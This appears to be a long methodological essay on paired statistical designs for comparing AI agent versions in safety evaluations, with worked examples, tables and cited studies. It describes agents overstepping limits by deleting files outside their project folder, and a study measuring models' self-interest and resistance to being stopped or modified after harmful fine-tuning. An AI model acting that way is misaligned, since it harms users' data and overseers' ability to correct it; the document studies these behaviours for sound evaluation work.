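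Kim and Sandholm first searched for the values that gave the lowest variance. According to the adjusted results, all 14 players had won more than two big blinds per hand, with small standard errors. They can't all have won, because one player's gain in poker is another's loss. The win rates were also implausibly large, since poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand immense. Kim and Sandholm then fitted the values separately for each player, once to make the player look like a winner and once to make the player look like a loser. Depending on the values used, every player, including Pluribus, appeared to win or lose on the same hands by more than 19 standard errors.

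Suppose, for example, that a simulator picks one email per run from 10,000 equally likely ones, and 500 runs happen to contain 500 different emails. The agent violates the rule in 25 of the runs, or 5%. An evaluator who wants to report 20% can give each email that arrived a luck value equal to its run's outcome minus 0.20, and give the other 9,500 emails whatever small positive value makes the average over all 10,000 zero. Subtracting the luck values then gives every run a score of exactly 0.20, with no variance.

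The proof fails at one particular step. If branch b has probability p(b) and value v(b), the average luck is

Σ p(b) × [v(b) − average value] = 0

This holds because chance picks the branch without regard to its value. In the example, the evaluator assigned the values after seeing which emails had arrived. The emails that arrived have an average value of −0.15 and the others have a slightly positive average, so the draw was no longer random relative to these values. The evaluator must therefore fix the value function before the evaluation, using only other data. For an agent test, this means recording in advance the predictor, its instructions and the list of events to correct for. Trying several predictors on the final runs and keeping the one that gives the clearest result is a milder form of the same mistake.

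Estimating a single coefficient from the evaluation data is much safer, because one number can't fit the peculiarities of 500 runs. Kim and Sandholm's value functions, by contrast, had a separate parameter for every situation in the data.

Evaluators without earlier data can split the runs into groups and correct each group with a value function fitted to the other groups. All runs of a scenario, from both arms, should stay in the same group, as in the search for side effects by Pope and colleagues. Kim and Sandholm split the Pluribus hands into ten groups in this way, without using Pluribus's strategy. Standard errors are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

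| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Raw results | 88 |
| Correction for cards, linear value function | 85 |
| Correction for cards, value function from a small training sample | 99 |
| The same, with less weight on uncertain hands | 75 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's own strategy, as originally published | 25 |

Correcting with the value function from the small sample made the estimate less precise than not correcting at all. Giving less weight to hands where that function was uncertain reduced the number of hands needed by 43% relative to the unweighted correction, and by about 27% relative to the raw results. The weighting can introduce bias if the weights are correlated with the results, although Kim and Sandholm estimated that the bias was small in this case.

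An evaluator can also guard against a poor value function by treating each run's total luck as a control variate with an average of zero and estimating its coefficient from pilot runs. If the value function is useless, the coefficient will be close to zero and the adjustment will do little harm.

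## Which statistical claims a paired design supports

Matching runs changes which results are independent, so the evaluator has to calculate error bars and tests from matched blocks instead of single runs, with the number of blocks as the sample size. A block is a group of runs that share a scenario, a seed or both, and whose random variation is independent of the variation in other blocks.

In the simplest file-deletion test, a block is one run of each version on one scenario. Ten runs of each version on 210 scenarios still make 210 blocks, and each block gives one difference between the two versions' averages. With antithetic draws, a block is four runs, one of each version with U and one of each with 1 − U. Twenty evenly spaced runs of one version count as one observation of its violation rate, so 500 such runs give 25 observations.

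A block can also contain several comparisons that share a seed, as in the intruder study by Ullah and colleagues, where each of the 30 seeds defined a block.

### Intervals and tests for matched pairs

For graded scores, averages of repeated runs, or large numbers of yes-or-no results, the usual choice is the paired t interval:

average difference ± t × S/√n

Here n is the number of blocks and S is the standard deviation of their differences. The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Estimating the average uses up one, which leaves n − 1. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78 with five blocks and close to 1.96 with hundreds. *Comparing System Configurations*, a textbook chapter on simulation, gives an example with ten pairs of runs that use common random numbers. The differences in cost have an average of 2.22 and a standard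 deviation of 0.55, so the interval is 1.83 to 2.61.

In the file-deletion comparison, 1,810 pairs with shared scenarios and separate draws would typically include 101 in which only the new version deleted a file and 65 in which only the old one did. With those counts, the paired t interval for the increase in the deletion rate is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

McNemar's exact test uses only the discordant pairs. If the two versions are interchangeable, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When k of d discordant pairs go in the more common direction, the two-sided p-value is

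2 × (the chance of at least k heads in d tosses of a fair coin)

If the split is exactly even, the p-value is 1. For 101 out of 166, it is about 0.007, which agrees with the t interval.

The t interval and the exact test can disagree when few pairs are discordant. For example, if only the new version deletes a file in four of 385 pairs, and the other pairs all agree, the t interval runs from 0.02 to 2.06 percentage points and excludes zero. But the exact test finds no significant difference, because its p-value is 12.5%, the chance that four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing scientific instruments, uses the exact test throughout because the common approximation is unreliable with so few discordant pairs. It also reports the discordant counts, so readers can see how few episodes a result depends on.

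Five discordant pairs in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so no result with five or fewer can be significant at the 5% level. *SudoBench* (2026) measured whether agents act only on authorized requests, with 45 scenario pairs for each type of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled four more unauthorized requests correctly when it could see the session's permissions, and none less well, an improvement of 8.9 percentage points with a p-value of 0.125. *SudoBench* calls comparisons with five or fewer discordant pairs statistically uninformative, because the test would miss an effect of any size.

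The sign-flip permutation test extends the coin-toss idea to graded differences. Suppose an evaluator runs both versions ten times on each of six scenarios, and the differences in violation rate are 30, 20, 10, 10, 0 and −10 points, for an average of 10. If the versions are interchangeable, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. A quarter of the 64 possible sign patterns give an average at least 10 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.25. With more scenarios, the evaluator can sample several thousand patterns instead of listing them all. When each version runs once per scenario and the outcome is yes or no, this test is the same as McNemar's.

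The sign-flip test suits averages or graded scores from a few blocks, where a t interval would depend heavily on the differences being normally distributed. But it tests whether the versions are interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than having the same average. An update that makes one scenario in 20 much worse and the others slightly better could leave the average unchanged and still produce a significant result.

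*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five procedures on simulated sets of 500 pairs. All had false-alarm rates within 1.1 points of the intended 5%. Where the usual formula predicted 80% power, the exact test typically had 76%, and the ordinary McNemar approximation and the paired bootstrap had 79%. On 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, two models differed by 0.46 points, which was significant at the 5% level by the approximation (p = 0.049) but not by the exact test (p = 0.054). Because this choice can decide a borderline case, the evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results.

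### Checking the 385-pair limit

The figure of 385 pairs under the best possible coupling relies on a normal approximation, which may be inaccurate with so few discordant pairs. On average, 7.7 of the 385 pairs would be discordant, all in the same direction, and the exact test needs at least six to reach significance. The chance of getting six or more is about 78%, slightly below the intended power of 80%, which would take 394 pairs.

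An evaluator who commits in advance to testing only for an increase can reach significance with five discordant pairs, if all five go against the new version, and has 88% power with 385 pairs. In a two-sided test, if one pair favors the new version, eight must go against it to reach significance, because seven out of eight gives a p-value of 0.07 and eight out of nine gives 0.04.

Even a significant result would leave the size of the increase uncertain. Eight discordant pairs out of 385 are compatible with an increase of about 0.9 to 4 percentage points, even assuming the update never prevents a violation.

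### Treating matched runs as independent

An evaluator who matches runs but analyzes them as independent groups leaves out the covariance. The table shows how this affects coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true difference over many repetitions. Its values are for a large sample with equal variances in both arms.

| Correlation within pairs | Coverage of a supposed 95% interval | False-alarm rate |
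|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| −0.3 | 91% | 9% |

Excess coverage lowers power, so pairing saves fewer runs. At a correlation of 0.5, analyzing the 1,119 pairs of the file-deletion comparison as independent groups lowers the power from 80% to about 52%.

Negative correlation is more dangerous because it makes the interval too narrow. It can occur with numerical outcomes, as in the inventory model in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*. In the file-deletion comparison, the correlation can't fall below about −0.06, so coverage would still be at least 94%.

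Evaluators can easily overlook that their data are paired. In one comparison, *NeutronGym* ran the same tasks in both arms but used Fisher's exact test, which is meant for independent groups, because the episodes were separate. Sharing tasks already pairs the arms, as Miller's analysis shows, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

An unpaired analysis can also overstate significance in very small samples. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model with human judges at noticing faults in the same audio clips. Seven of 48 comparisons were significant using intervals for independent groups, but only two were significant in an exact paired test. Each comparison had at most eight clips, and several of those that failed the exact test had only five discordant clips in the same direction, too few for significance.

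### The price of pairing with few seeds

Five runs of each version give eight degrees of freedom if the groups are independent, but only four if the runs are paired. The multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78, so the paired interval is narrower only if

2.78 × √(1 − ρ) < 2.31

which requires a correlation above roughly 0.31. (This assumes equal variances and ignores chance variation in the estimated standard deviations.)

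| Pairs | Multiplier, independent groups | Multiplier, paired | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

With 22 seeds, Sharma's lowest correlation was 0.68, far above the 0.06 needed to make up for the degrees of freedom lost by pairing. *Comparing System Configurations* suggests that this loss rarely matters above 30 pairs.

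If the runs share seeds, the evaluator shouldn't calculate both the paired and unpaired intervals and report the narrower one. The unpaired interval will be narrower mainly when the correlation is low or negative, and its coverage is too low when the correlation is negative. An evaluator who expects little correlation and can do only five runs per version should use independent seeds.

With five pairs, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if every pair favors the same version. A two-sided result from five pairs that is significant at the 0.05 level therefore depends on assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

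### Why coupling can change a win rate

A version wins a pair if it follows the rule and the other version doesn't. A version's win rate depends on how the evaluator pairs the runs, but the difference between the two versions' violation rates doesn't.

| Design | Old version wins | New version wins | Ties | Wins minus losses for the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scenarios, separate draws | 5.6% | 3.6% | 90.8% | 2 points |
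| Best possible coupling | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2 points |

The old version wins 61% of the pairs that aren't ties with separate draws and all of them with the best coupling, although each version's behavior is the same in both cases.

The same problem affects statements such as "the update introduced a violation in 2% of runs." For the same violation rates, the share of pairs in which only the new version breaks the rule can be anywhere from 2% to 7%, depending on the coupling.

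With three or more models, the coupling can change their ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with one preferred answer and one alternative. A model wins when it gives the preferred answer and its opponent doesn't. Each model's win rate is its average over both questions and both opponents.

| Model | Preferred answer, question 1 | Preferred answer, question 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
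|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| m2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| m3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

On question 1, m3 beats m1 in 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of pairs with separate draws. With shared draws from a counterfactually stable sampler, m3 gives the preferred answer whenever m1 does, so it beats m1 only in the 10% of pairs where m3 gives that answer and m1 does not. Sharing draws changes the ranking from m3, m2, m1 to m1, m3, m2.

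The change comes from wins that occur by chance. On question 1, m2 and m3 are both close to 50%, so with separate draws each often beats the other by luck. Sharing draws removes most of these wins. Under both designs, wins minus losses average +0.75 points for m1, 0 for m3 and −0.75 for m2, the same order as their average scores.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared six Llama models on 500 user questions with ten seeds, using GPT-4o as the judge. With separate random draws, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 38.6% and its 8-bit copy 38.3%, too close to distinguish, so both ranked first. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first. Sharing draws increased the number of ties between the two by 24%.

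The reported margins of error, 0.2 points either way, are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 500 questions, margins that small would require a model's win rate to vary by only about 2 points from question to question. The new ranking may therefore hold only for these questions.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that models should share random draws so that none appears better because of sampling luck. Two identical copies of a model that share draws always produce the same reply, so a consistent judge would call every comparison a tie. With separate draws, each copy sometimes beats the other.

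The argument for separate draws is that they match how people use the models. Someone who sends a request to two services gets two independently sampled replies, and the ordinary win rate is the chance that they prefer one model's reply to the other's. That win rate depends only on the two models and the judge, while the win rate with shared draws also depends on the sampler, and even on the order of the vocabulary if the software uses inverse-transform sampling.

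For a safety comparison, the difference in violation rates does not depend on how runs are paired. The same is true of wins minus losses for yes-or-no outcomes, but with graded outcomes the pairing can change the result. For example, two versions might each score 1, 2 and 3 equally often. If a coupling pairs the first version's 1 with the second's 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, the second version wins two-thirds of the time and loses the rest, even though both versions have the same score distribution.

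### Many versions on one set of seeds

Developers often compare several candidates with the same old version. If the old version happened to break the rule less often than usual in its runs, every candidate will look worse by comparison. Even when the runs in every arm are independent, two comparisons that share the old version's results have a correlation of 0.5 if the variances are equal. Five significant increases from such comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than five from separate experiments.

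Testing five harmless candidates at the 5% level gives up to a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the comparisons, so each candidate gets a 99% interval. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however the comparisons are correlated. In the file-deletion example, the correction raises the number of scenarios needed from 1,810 to about 2,690.

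Some procedures use the structure of the comparisons to get slightly narrower intervals than Bonferroni. Dunnett's compares every candidate with one control, Tukey's compares all pairs, and Hsu's compares each system with the best of the others. For five candidates and independent arms, Dunnett's multiplier is 2.51, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni. *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* (Yang and Nelson, 1991) adapted all three procedures to use these variance reduction techniques. When a true difference existed, the adapted versions were more likely to produce intervals that contained it and excluded zero.

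*Control-Variate Models of Common Random Numbers for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* notes that exact simultaneous inference is typically impossible when more than two systems share random numbers, and proposes a model of the shared randomness that makes it possible. *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* offers two methods for choosing the best system. The Bonferroni method is always conservative. The other is exact if the difference between any two systems has the same variance, and may otherwise give slightly too many false alarms. Model checkpoints are unlikely to meet this condition, because an early checkpoint resembles the original model much more than a late one does.

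An evaluator who varies several things at once, such as the model, the prompt and the temperature, can fit one regression to all the results. The regression analysis in *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* (Kleijnen, 1988) allows the errors of different configurations to be correlated in any pattern. But ten configurations have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, and standard methods for such a regression need to invert the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with ten seeds or fewer.

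Pooling results across models doesn't add scenarios. *SudoBench* tested the same scenarios on ten models and warns that a pooled test would count each scenario ten times, which would make the p-value too small. Its main claims rest instead on how many models show an effect. Of its 90 main comparisons, 63 were significant, and 51 remained so after a Bonferroni correction.

Repeated testing as results arrive also needs a correction, because an evaluator who keeps adding seeds until the difference becomes significant will report too many false differences. Kotawala calculated that, on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions, a test that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test.

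### Reusing seeds and scenarios

A shared set of seeds becomes less useful once developers change the agent in response to its results on them. Suppose a developer sees that the agent deletes a backup in one scenario when a warning arrives late, and adds an instruction for that case. Rerunning the same seeds will show an improvement, but the agent may still fail when the warning arrives at another time, which new seeds would expose. If the developer has tuned the agent to the scenario itself, the evaluator needs new scenarios and has to run both versions of the agent on them to keep the comparison paired.

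Building a test set from past failures causes the same bias as choosing restart points based on what happened after them. Under the variances assumed in the file-deletion example, a new version identical to the old one but run with separate random draws would break the rule in 25% of the scenarios where the old version had broken it. Rerunning the old version on those scenarios with fresh draws gives a fair baseline.

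Choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. If 27 versions all have a true violation rate of 7%, and each gets 1,810 independent runs, the lowest observed rate will average about 5.8%. Sharing scenarios and seeds reduces this bias, because chance variation that affects every version equally doesn't change their ranking. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the lowest observed rate would average about 6.2%.

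*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much a model's rating would rise from reporting only the best of 27 equally good variants. The paper uses 27 because Meta privately tested that many Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena before launch. On a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, the expected increase is 45 Elo points (the arena's rating scale) with human votes, 56 with one judge model and one prompt, and 32 when averaging over three judges and five prompts.

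A hidden test set offers some protection against overfitting. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a program in which the US standards agency tests models on data that developers can't see. But developers can still learn from the scores if they submit often enough, so a final comparison needs scenarios and seeds that weren't used in earlier decisions.

### The tested scenarios and the wider population

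A significant difference between two models may hold only for the scenarios in the test, or it may also hold for a wider population of similar scenarios. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on the test scenarios "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

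Consider 100 scenarios with 20 runs of each version per scenario, and an observed increase of 1.4 points in the violation rate. The two targets then require different intervals:

| Target | Variance of the estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 scenarios | 0.0906/2,000 | 0.1 to 2.7 points |
| Similar scenarios | 0.0016/100 + 0.0906/2,000 | −0.1 to 2.9 points |

If the update's effect varied more between scenarios, with a variance of 0.010, the second interval would widen to roughly −1.0 to 3.8 points.

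Calculating the second interval correctly isn't enough to justify the wider claim, because the formula treats the scenarios as a random sample. *SudoBench* uses hand-written scenarios and limits its statistical claims to that set. It also repeats the test in a fictional hospital instead of a consulting firm. The main effects appeared again, but the difficulty of some tasks changed, so the paper predicts that differences between conditions will carry over better than absolute rates.

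The choice of judge, prompt wording and agent program also limits what an evaluator can claim. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for such choices. On 141 replies from a safety benchmark, differences involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Scoring more replies doesn't remove the effect of a strict judge. In simulations with Chatbot Arena data, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt covered the average over all judges and prompts reasonably well with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

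Those figures probably overstate the problem for paired differences. If a judge wrongly flags an extra 3% of runs in both arms, the error cancels, but missed violations still distort the difference. A judge that catches 80% of violations in each arm reduces a 2-point increase to 1.6 points. If it catches 90% of the old version's violations but only 70% of the new one's, perhaps because the new version describes its actions more reassuringly, the increase shrinks to 0.4 points. Messing's method doesn't measure this interaction between judge and model, so the evaluator would have to compare the judge's labels with human labels in each arm.

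Messing also reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals didn't overlap for four of 16 neighboring pairs of models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the variation between agent programs, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The published intervals were too narrow for claims about other tasks or programs, though overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equal.

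A comparison of two finished models also can't show whether the same training method would make another model worse. Sharma's intervals include random variation in training because each seed started a new learning process. An evaluator comparing one old model with one new one has only one example of the update, no matter how many scenarios and seeds the two models share.

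## A worked design for one behavioral comparison

Suppose an evaluator has 300 scenarios that tempt an agent to delete files outside its project folder, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 5% to 7%. Both versions of the agent will face every scenario. The simulator computes its random events from event names, and the evaluator runs both models on its own servers, so the two versions can share emails, timeouts and token draws. With independent runs, each version would need 2,210 runs. Sharing lowers that number by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two versions' results, which nobody knows beforehand.

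### Comparing the old version with itself

The evaluator starts by putting the old version in both arms. The true difference is then zero, so a consistent gap between the arms must come from the test itself. For example, one arm might find files that the other left behind, or use a different build of the judge.

Suppose the evaluator picks 100 scenarios and runs the old version in both arms, using the same five seeds per scenario in each, for 1,000 runs in total. Every run in the first arm has one counterpart with the same seed and four with other seeds. Under the variances assumed earlier, about 7.5% of the pairs with different seeds should disagree, which is twice the old version's within-scenario variance of 0.0375. Pairs with the same seed can disagree only because of randomness that the seed doesn't control, such as rounding on the servers. If 5% of them disagree, the correlation between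 same-seed runs within a scenario is 1 − 5/7.5, or 0.33.

The old and new versions will probably have a lower correlation than this, because their token probabilities differ. If same-seed pairs disagree about as often as different-seed pairs, sharing a seed controls little of the randomness that affects the outcome. The evaluator should then check the software for faults before trying a more elaborate design.

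With 5% of the 500 same-seed pairs discordant, the standard error of the difference between the arms is 1 percentage point. A null test of this size detects large faults but could easily miss a bias of 1 point.

The evaluator should estimate the noise from the variation within each scenario rather than from the spread of a few overall scores. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% success rate, the variance of the noise estimate was about 500 times higher using the five overall scores than using the variation within each question. By the same calculation, the factor would be about 15 at a 5% violation rate.

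A second kind of null test checks the software that differs between the arms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included an arm that used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any other difference in quality points to a programming error. This arm exposed two defects during development. An evaluator who serves the new version through a new program can run a similar test by serving the old version through both programs.

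### Piloting both versions

Next, the evaluator runs the new version on the same 100 scenarios and seeds, which takes another 500 runs. With K repeats per scenario, the pilot gives four estimates:

- The within-scenario variance of each version is the variance of its K outcomes in a scenario, averaged over scenarios.
- The within-scenario covariance comes from matching runs by seed and averaging over scenarios in the same way.
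- The within-scenario correlation, r, is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.
- The effect variance, ω², is the variance of the scenario-level differences minus the noise left in them, which is (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)/K.

(The variances in these formulas divide by one less than the number of observations.)

The estimated correlation will be imprecise because most of the information comes from the few scenarios in which violations happen. If the scenarios' violation rates follow beta distributions with the means and variances assumed earlier, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 when the true correlation is zero, about twice the standard error that 500 pairs of ordinary measurements would give. The evaluator can get an interval by resampling whole scenarios. Suppose the estimate is 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.5.

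The effect variance is even harder to estimate. The standard error of its estimate in this pilot would be at least 0.002, more than the variance's assumed value of 0.0016.

Published advice on the number of repeats in a pilot varies widely. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that two or three runs per problem were enough to split the noise into its parts on a code-writing test. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimated split stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks, and only after 32 or more on complex reasoning. The code-writing test was an easy case because repeated runs of a problem usually gave the same result.

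Agents that search the web look more like the harder cases. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared two ways of planning searches on questions that require combining several documents. With two searches per question, differences between questions seemed to account for 69.5% of the variance and differences between searches for 16.5%. With five searches on the same 48 questions, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. However, when the number of repeats was fixed, scaling the standard error from a 96-question pilot by the square root of the number of questions predicted the standard error of a larger test to within 3.5%. An evaluator who has already chosen a number of repeats may therefore do best to pilot with that number.

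In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) measured how much of the noise a shared world can remove. A small language model handled customer requests in a simulated office where tools failed or returned old data or truncated lists. The faults depended on event names, as in the method of Buffalo and colleagues. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib ran the agent eight times under each of eight fault schedules. The schedules explained 33% to 38% of the variance in success within a task, and the 95% intervals all lay above 20%.

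A share of that size would reduce the number of pairs needed in the file-deletion comparison by about a third. But Sakib tuned the faults to matter, with a 25% chance of a fault on each eligible tool call. The runs also came from one model, and the outcome was task success, not misconduct. An ordinary office simulation may well give a much smaller share.

### Pairs and repeats

When the arms share scenarios and random numbers, the variance of a single paired difference is

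0.0016 + 0.0906 − 2r√(0.0375 × 0.0531)

With K repeats, every term after the first is divided by K. The table shows how many pairs are needed if each pair uses a new scenario, and how many repeats are needed if the evaluator has only 300 scenarios.

| Within-scenario correlation | Pairs, one run per arm | Repeats per arm with 300 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,985 | 8 |
| 0 | 1,810 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1,635 | 6 |
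| 0.3 | 1,285 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 935 | 4 |

The right-hand column can be checked by multiplying the variance by 7.85/0.0004, which gives the number of scenarios required. With seven repeats and no correlation, the variance is 0.0016 + 0.0906/7, or 0.0145, which requires 286 scenarios. Six repeats would require 328. At a correlation of 0.5, four repeats require 257 scenarios and three would require 333.

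The table stops at a correlation of 0.5 because the correlation can't exceed about 0.64 with the bell curve of effects assumed earlier.

Standard calculators can get the required number of pairs badly wrong. Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut, which is to multiply a calculator's sample size for independent groups by one minus the overall correlation between the arms. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 pairs instead of 1,028. Entering an overall correlation of zero reveals the error. For success rates of 5% and 7%, the shortcut then gives about 1,100 pairs, when the answer should be about 2,210.

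Seven repeats are a better choice than the five suggested by the pilot's estimated correlation of 0.3. Seven would be enough without any benefit from sharing. If the correlation really is 0.3, the two extra repeats keep the power at 80% even if the effect variance is 0.0062, almost four times the assumed value. The pilot can't rule out a variance that large.

The pilot may not save enough runs to justify itself in a single comparison. Going from seven repeats to five saves 1,200 runs, while the null test and pilot took 1,500. Both make more sense when a developer will test many updates with the same scenarios and software. For a one-off comparison, the evaluator can run a small null test, share whatever takes no extra work to share, plan for a correlation of zero and measure the actual correlation in the final data.

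### When new scenarios cost money

An evaluator who can still write more scenarios has to weigh them against repeats. If a scenario costs c, a run costs d, and each scenario gets K runs per arm, then n scenarios cost n(c + 2Kd). Write W for the within-scenario variance of a paired difference, which is 0.0906 without any benefit from shared randomness. Since n has to be proportional to ω² + W/K, the total cost is proportional to

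(ω² + W/K)(c + 2Kd)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on K. One is 2dω²K, which grows with the number of repeats, and the other is cW/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

K = √[(W/ω²) × (c/2d)]

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the same kind of formula for one model's score. On its code-writing test, the ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance was only 0.28, so repeated runs were worthwhile only when a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. In the file-deletion comparison, the ratio is 57 because pairing has removed most of the variation between scenarios.

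Suppose writing and checking a scenario costs $40 and a run costs $2. The formula gives 24 repeats. The last column shows the power of each design if the effect variance is really 0.010.

| Repeats per arm | Scenarios | Total cost | Power if the effect varies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,810 | $79,640 | 77% |
| 7 | 286 | $19,448 | 61% |
| 12 | 180 | $15,840 | 53% |
| 24 | 106 | $14,416 | 42% |
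| 48 | 69 | $16,008 | 33% |

Using half or double the best number of repeats adds only about 10% to the cost. But a design with few scenarios loses much more power if the update's effect varies more than expected. Since the pilot gives a very imprecise estimate of this variation, it makes sense to use fewer repeats and more scenarios than the formula gives.

The case for using more questions is stronger when the questions already exist. Ning and colleagues compared three designs that each used about 34 million tokens. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions and two searches per question, 1.18 points with 298 questions and three searches per question, and 1.54 points with 174 questions, two searches per question and five answers per search.

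The evaluator could also give some scenarios more repeats than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On a set of programming problems, its confidence intervals for one model's score were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes running each question a few times, then assigning the remaining runs in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation.

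That rule underestimates the rate of rare violations. A scenario with a 10% violation rate will show no violations in five pilot runs 59% of the time. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more runs and its recorded rate stays at zero. Even if the scenario got unlimited extra runs whenever the pilot did show a violation, its recorded rate would average about 4% instead of 10%. Giving every scenario the same number of repeats avoids this bias.

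### The result

The final test runs each version seven times on each of the 300 scenarios, using fresh seeds, for a total of 4,200 runs. The evaluator can include the pilot's scenarios if nobody has changed them or either version of the agent in response to the pilot's results. Suppose the old version deletes forbidden files in 107 of its 2,100 runs (5.1%) and the new version does so in 149 of its 2,100 (7.1%). With the assumed variances and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error calculated from the 300 scenario averages is about 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the increase is 0.8 to 3.2 points.

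This is good evidence that the new version deletes forbidden files more often in scenarios like these. It doesn't show whether the increase exceeds 1 point, which could matter if the developer had decided beforehand to tolerate a smaller increase.

If the new version had broken the rule in 111 runs, the observed increase would have been 0.2 points. With the same standard error, the 90% interval would run from −0.8 to 1.2 points. The evaluator could report that any change was probably smaller than 1.2 points either way, which is more informative than "no significant difference".

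If only these 300 scenarios matter, choosing them adds no variance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the general rule for testing M items from a fixed list of N, which is to multiply the variance between items by roughly 1 − M/N. With all 300 tested, six repeats would have been enough.

### An instrument for behavioral drift

A month after the study of output quality, Kaplan (2026) applied a similar design to misbehavior in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after further training. Thirty questions tested self-interest by checking whether the model turned down resources or access that its task didn't need. Another thirty tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Each question came in six paraphrases. Kaplan also used 35 requests from HarmBench,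 a public set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. A classifier model labeled the answers.

Each model version answered every prompt twice, so comparing the two sets of answers provided a null test without a separate experiment. Across 40 model versions and settings, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such exclusions in 40.

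To show that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The baseline was a model trained on correct answers to the same questions, which isolated the effect of the harmful answers from that of extra training. The table gives the change in Qwen's rate of acceptable self-interest answers, in percentage points.

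| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would have missed a 30-point change in the same model with reasoning off, even with more seeds or better pairing.

Kaplan also broke down the noise in the self-interest comparisons by source. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of it and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from effects that varied between questions. A better classifier would therefore have improved precision very little.

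The smallest change detectable with 80% power was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 points for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Detecting a 2-point shift in self-interest would take about 77 questions in the best of these cases and about 875 in the worst.

For comparisons that showed no clear change, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 2.9 points of the baseline. For Llama, comparing the original model with the one trained on correct answers ruled out only changes of more than 8.6 points.

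The 2.9-point bound is somewhat optimistic, because the two Qwen models ran on different server instances. Readings of the unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between instances, which is more than the shift in the file-deletion example.

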